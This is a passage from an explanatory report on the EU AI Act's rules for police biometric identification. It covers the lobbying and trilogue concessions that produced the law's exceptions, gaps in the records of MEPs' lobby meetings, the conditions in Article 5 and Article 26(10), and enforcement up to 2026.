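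The companies' other main concern, which systems would count as high-risk, sometimes involved biometrics. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, objected to the high-risk label for biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodily features. That is a separate issue from whether police may use facial recognition to search a crowd.

The makers of identification technology also lobbied, as their position papers show more clearly than the meeting records. In September 2023, three months after Parliament voted for the ban, Eurosmart (2023), which represents the digital security industry, complained that Parliament wanted to restrict biometric identification considerably "without proper evaluation" of the effects on internal security and Europe's industrial leadership. The following month, the Security Industry Association (2023), which has more than 1,400 member companies,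 wrote a joint letter with ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and the International Biometrics + Identity Association. They asked lawmakers to protect "safety and security-enhancing technology products" and made recommendations on the bans in Article 5.

Larger technology companies also had an interest in these rules. *Biometrics AI Explained* (2023), a paper from the tech trade association CCIA Europe, sets out the new requirements and prohibitions for biometric systems. Its opening page links to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, so the association evidently had consumer products in mind as well as police cameras. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, from the campaign group EDRi, describes strong opposition from "industry and conservative lawmakers" to bans.

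None of the organisations that *Byte by byte* names as leading lobbyists is a specialist biometrics firm or a police body. This is weak evidence that such organisations did not lobby, because the study was about Big Tech and a small camera company with two or three meetings would never reach the top of its ranking. Some of the large companies' meetings listed under the title "AI Act" may also have dealt with biometrics.

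Police forces could also be missing from the declarations because the current rule covers interest representatives and the public authorities of *non-EU* countries. A member who met the German federal police would not normally have to declare it. Police forces had another route into the negotiations through national governments, which pressed for exceptions on their behalf.

### How much goes unrecorded

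For most of the AI Act's passage through Parliament, the records had large gaps. Teixeira and colleagues found that many rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs broke the rule requiring them to publish their meetings, and that nobody enforced it. Most other members published nothing. In the last of the three years studied, Greens/EFA and Renew were the only groups in which more than half the members declared at least one meeting. The rule did not cover members' assistants or the political groups' policy advisers, whom lobbyists also target.

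These gaps distort comparisons between members. A Green who declares 300 meetings will look closer to lobbyists than a conservative who declares none, although the conservative may have met lobbyists without declaring it. The gaps could also skew Corporate Europe Observatory's totals. Porche (2025) reports in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* that members on the left meet civil society more often, while those on the right prefer industry. If Greens declare more of their meetings than conservatives do, industry's real share of AI meetings in Parliament could be higher than two-thirds.

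Porche's article presents Transparency International EU's analysis of the first year under the wider obligation, in the Parliament elected in 2024. Members published more than 30,000 meetings, a 314% increase over a similar period in the previous term, according to Porche. Totals from Teixeira and colleagues suggest the increase was closer to a tripling. Many of the additional meetings probably would not have appeared in the records while Parliament was negotiating the AI Act.

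Even so, 88 members had not declared a single meeting. Porche thinks it more plausible that they failed to declare meetings than that they met nobody. "Exchange of views" was among the most common subjects, and a keyword search would miss meetings described that way. In about half the entries, members had typed an organisation's name by hand instead of linking to the EU's lobby register, so the same organisation can appear under several names. Members can also add, change or delete entries later, as MP of the Week points out, so searches on different dates may give different totals.

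Members have to declare only scheduled meetings, but much lobbying also happens outside them. In April 2022, Google sponsored a Politico conference at which one of its vice-presidents argued against applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose models. Schyns reports that the speakers included Voss and the rapporteur Brando Benifei. Other lobbying took place in national capitals. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the German start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries in Berlin between June and November 2023. The European Parliament's lists would not include these meetings.

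## What does the final law allow on biometric identification?

The AI Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, with three exceptions that each country can choose to allow. Police may search recordings in connection with any crime, however minor, and the Act's safeguards for those searches will not apply until December 2027. In June 2023, Parliament had voted for a full ban on live identification, but its negotiators gave that up in the trilogue six months later.

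### How the ban got its exceptions

The negotiators met four times between June and October 2023 and left the bans and police use until last. In November, Parliament was seriously considering allowing some live biometric identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final round lasted from 6 to 8 December. An official who was there recalled that the negotiators talked through one night and started on the bans at six in the morning.

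EU governments got most of what they wanted on the bans. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to the national ambassadors about the deal, records that the agreed list of bans included the changes from the governments' negotiating mandate. To keep the exceptions for police, the Council had to agree that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise high-risk AI in policing.

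*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) shows which governments pressed hardest for exceptions. It draws on more than 100 internal Council documents analysed for Investigate Europe, a network of journalists. In November 2022, seven months before Parliament voted, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence must stay "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live identification. Greece wanted the ban not to apply in prisons and border zones.

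France got its exclusion for national security. One source on Parliament's side described national security as among the toughest battles and added, "we lost it". Greece got much of what it wanted through a recital, which states that publicly accessible spaces do not include prisons or border control. The governments that wanted more crimes on the list were less successful. The final list has 16 entries, while the Commission's proposal had relied on the 32 categories of the European Arrest Warrant. The minutes are good evidence of what governments demanded, but not of why Parliament's negotiators gave way.

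### The vote of March 2024

Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. A press release from that day, Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, announced that the Pirate members would vote against it. Breyer wrote that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "ending up legitimising it". Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate who had worked on the Act for the culture and education committee, liked parts of it, such as rules for software that monitors students during online exams, but thought the negatives outweighed the positives.

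Most of their group, the Greens/EFA, backed the Act, with 58 members voting for it and six against, according to European Parliament figures. The six could include all four Pirates in the group, which fits the announcement, but the group totals do not show how Breyer voted. The Left was the only group in which a majority voted against the Act.

The rapporteur Brando Benifei defended the compromise, saying that thanks to Parliament, Europe would ban unacceptable AI practices and protect the rights of workers and citizens (Table.Media, 2024). The European Parliament listed the limits on police use of biometric identification among the law's main achievements. This is fair if the law is compared with having no AI Act, since the EU previously had no common list of purposes for live identification. Breyer was comparing it with the full ban that Parliament had adopted nine months earlier.

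### When may police identify people live?

In the text that the Council of the European Union published, Article 5 lets police use live identification only when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
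- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years

Annex II covers terrorism, human trafficking, the sexual exploitation of children, murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, hostage-taking, organised or armed robbery, sabotage, the hijacking of aircraft or ships, and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. It also covers trafficking in drugs, weapons, nuclear material and human organs, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the listed offences. The vaguest entry is "environmental crime", which could range from illegal logging to dumping toxic waste, though the four-year threshold excludes minor cases.

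A country must first pass a law that allows live identification and specifies which of these purposes and offences it covers. The police then have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and apply to a judge or an independent administrative authority for each use. The judge or authority may approve a use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the period, area and people concerned to what is strictly necessary. If someone has abducted a child, for example, the police might ask to search for the child and the suspect at a city's railway stations for two days.

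In an urgent case the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so an unauthorised search could run for longer than a day unless national law prevents it. Police must report each use to the data protection authority, and they may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a match from the system.

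The ban covers only use for law enforcement. Companies can still develop and sell live identification systems, and the ban does not stop a supermarket from using one, although the General Data Protection Regulation restricts such use.

### Would 6,000 wanted people justify permanent surveillance?

Breyer thought the exception for suspects would make the limits meaningless. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he pointed out that over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences. He argued that any public space could therefore come under permanent face surveillance.

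The conclusion does not follow from the number, because police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", and the authority must be satisfied that it is necessary to search that place at that time. For example, a murderer being on the run somewhere in Europe does not make it necessary to scan a particular square in Lisbon.

The number is also a poor argument for scanning everywhere. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so 6,000 wanted people are one in 75,000. If they were spread evenly, one or two of them would pass through a station with 100,000 different passengers each day, while scanning would set off about 100 false alarms at the 0.1% rate police have cited. An authority that takes proportionality seriously would have good reason to refuse it.

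The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans give some support to a narrow reading. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur based on these guidelines, gives police face recognition cameras in a shopping mall as an example of a banned use. If Breyer were right, the police could keep such cameras running permanently because one of the 6,000 might shop there. But the guidelines are not binding, so the courts will make the final decision.

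Breyer's warning is still a reasonable prediction of what lenient authorities would do. Article 5 doesn't limit how long an authorisation can last or how many people can be on a search list, and police can apply again when an authorisation runs out. If a country's judges approved every request, its busiest stations could come close to permanent surveillance. That would probably break the law, but someone would have to challenge it.

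### Can police search recordings for petty offences?

Police have much more freedom with recordings. The Act classes software that identifies people in recordings as high-risk but does not ban it. Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires police to get authorisation when they search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. The authorisation can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review, and police can request it up to 48 hours late.

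The police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a video showed an unknown man throwing a stone at a demonstration, they could compare his face with a photo archive to learn his name without authorisation. They would need authorisation to then trace him through a week of footage from the city's cameras.

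| | Live identification (Article 5) | Recordings (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Offences for which police may look for suspects | 16 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | In advance, or requested within 24 hours if urgent | In advance or requested within 48 hours, none for initial identification |
| Specific national law required by the AI Act | Yes | No |
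| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, later for many existing systems |

Breyer is right that the rule has no threshold for serious crime. Parliament's position had one, and he complained that negotiators had dropped it even though Parliament had publicly announced it. He predicted that cities would use facial recognition to drive out homeless people for trespassing, as he said had happened in Como, Italy, or to prosecute graffiti sprayers for damaging property. He was also right that the Act did not exclude searches like those after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Act forbids *untargeted* searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person, and the Hamburg police had such a link because they were investigating crimes.

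Breyer goes too far in calling these searches "green-lighted". The EU's directive on data protection in policing still applies, and it allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. A court could well decide that tracing a graffiti sprayer through a city's camera footage fails this test. Countries can also pass stricter laws. The AI Act leaves it to these other rules whether police may run such searches for petty offences, whereas Parliament's version would have settled this in the Act itself.

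The rules for live identification and for recordings differ greatly, so the boundary between them matters. Like the Commission's proposal, the final Act counts identification after a short delay as live, but it sets no maximum delay. A police force that searched its footage every hour could claim to be working with recordings.

### Emotions, categories and national security

Article 5 also bans building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. Unlike the ban on live identification, this one has no exception for police.

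The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, and even there the Act allows it for medical or safety reasons. Police and border guards may use it under the high-risk rules, so a lie detector like iBorderCtrl, the project Breyer went to court over, remains possible. Automated behavioural surveillance, which Article 5 does not mention, also remains possible. In May 2023, France's constitutional court had already approved AI-powered video surveillance for the Paris Olympics.

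Software may not use people's bodily features to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Under the same article, the ban does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police are free to use such systems, and Breyer likewise listed "racial classification" among the technologies still open to governments. The exception may be narrower than that, since the example given in a recital is sorting images by hair or eye colour. However, France had told the other governments that it wanted to be able to search for people by a badge or accessory expressing a belief, if they were involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk. The courts will have to decide how far the exception goes.

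None of these rules apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. According to Maggiore and colleagues, police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations. This is less certain, because the Act would cover a system that police also used for ordinary investigations. The larger problem is that governments initially decide what counts as national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the EU's Court of Justice requires such exceptions to be read very narrowly, and that governments must justify them.

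### Does the Act legitimise surveillance?

The Act does not itself authorise police to use live identification. Article 5 lets each country decide whether to allow it, and the ban applies in full where a country has passed no law allowing it. A recital states that the Act is not intended to provide a legal basis for processing personal data under the policing directive, as Breyer had also wanted the recitals to make clear. EDRi notes that countries can also ban all live identification by police at any time and extend the ban to private companies.

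Breyer and Kolaja also made a political argument. Breyer called the Act an "instruction manual" for governments, and Kolaja said it created a legal framework in practice. A minister who wants face surveillance can now copy the three purposes into a national bill and present it as complying with EU law. The 2021 letter from Breyer and his colleagues warned of something similar. But governments could already propose such laws before the AI Act, and they now have to meet new conditions.

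Experts disagree about what the exceptions will mean in practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that practices the Act exempts are not necessarily legal, because national constitutions also protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answered that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Ekker is right about the law, but van Brakel's objection matters more for people whose faces the police have already scanned.

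### What has changed since February 2025?

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The series describes enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. The lack of announced action could mean that police are obeying the law or that nobody is checking.

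In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act for the first time. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the ban on live identification in force but postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 26. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

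The delay therefore covers the rule on recordings. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require police to get authorisation before searching footage for a face, and its ban on untargeted searches does not apply either. Police still have to follow data protection law and their national rules.

Some forces will have even longer, because a system already in use when the rules start falls under them only if its design changes significantly, or from 2 August 2030 if public authorities use it. The 2024 law already set that deadline, but the amendment gives police another 16 months to introduce systems that count as existing ones. A force that installs new search software in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the Act's safeguards apply.

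Italy has started using live facial recognition, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. Two months earlier, on 30 July 2026, its Chamber of Deputies had halted a vote on new rules for facial recognition and video surveillance after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). Italy was among the governments that had asked for a longer list of crimes. Breyer's prediction that governments would use the exceptions has come true there, but whether the Italian system is legal depends on the conditions in its national law and on how narrowly the authorities approve each use.

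In 2025 Hungary criminalised taking part in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Attending a Pride march is not among the 16 offences in Annex II, so police may not use live cameras to identify people for it. Article 5 does not prohibit searching recordings afterwards, and Article 26(10) does not apply yet. Even when it does, police could argue that they are investigating a criminal offence, because the rule does not set a minimum level of seriousness.
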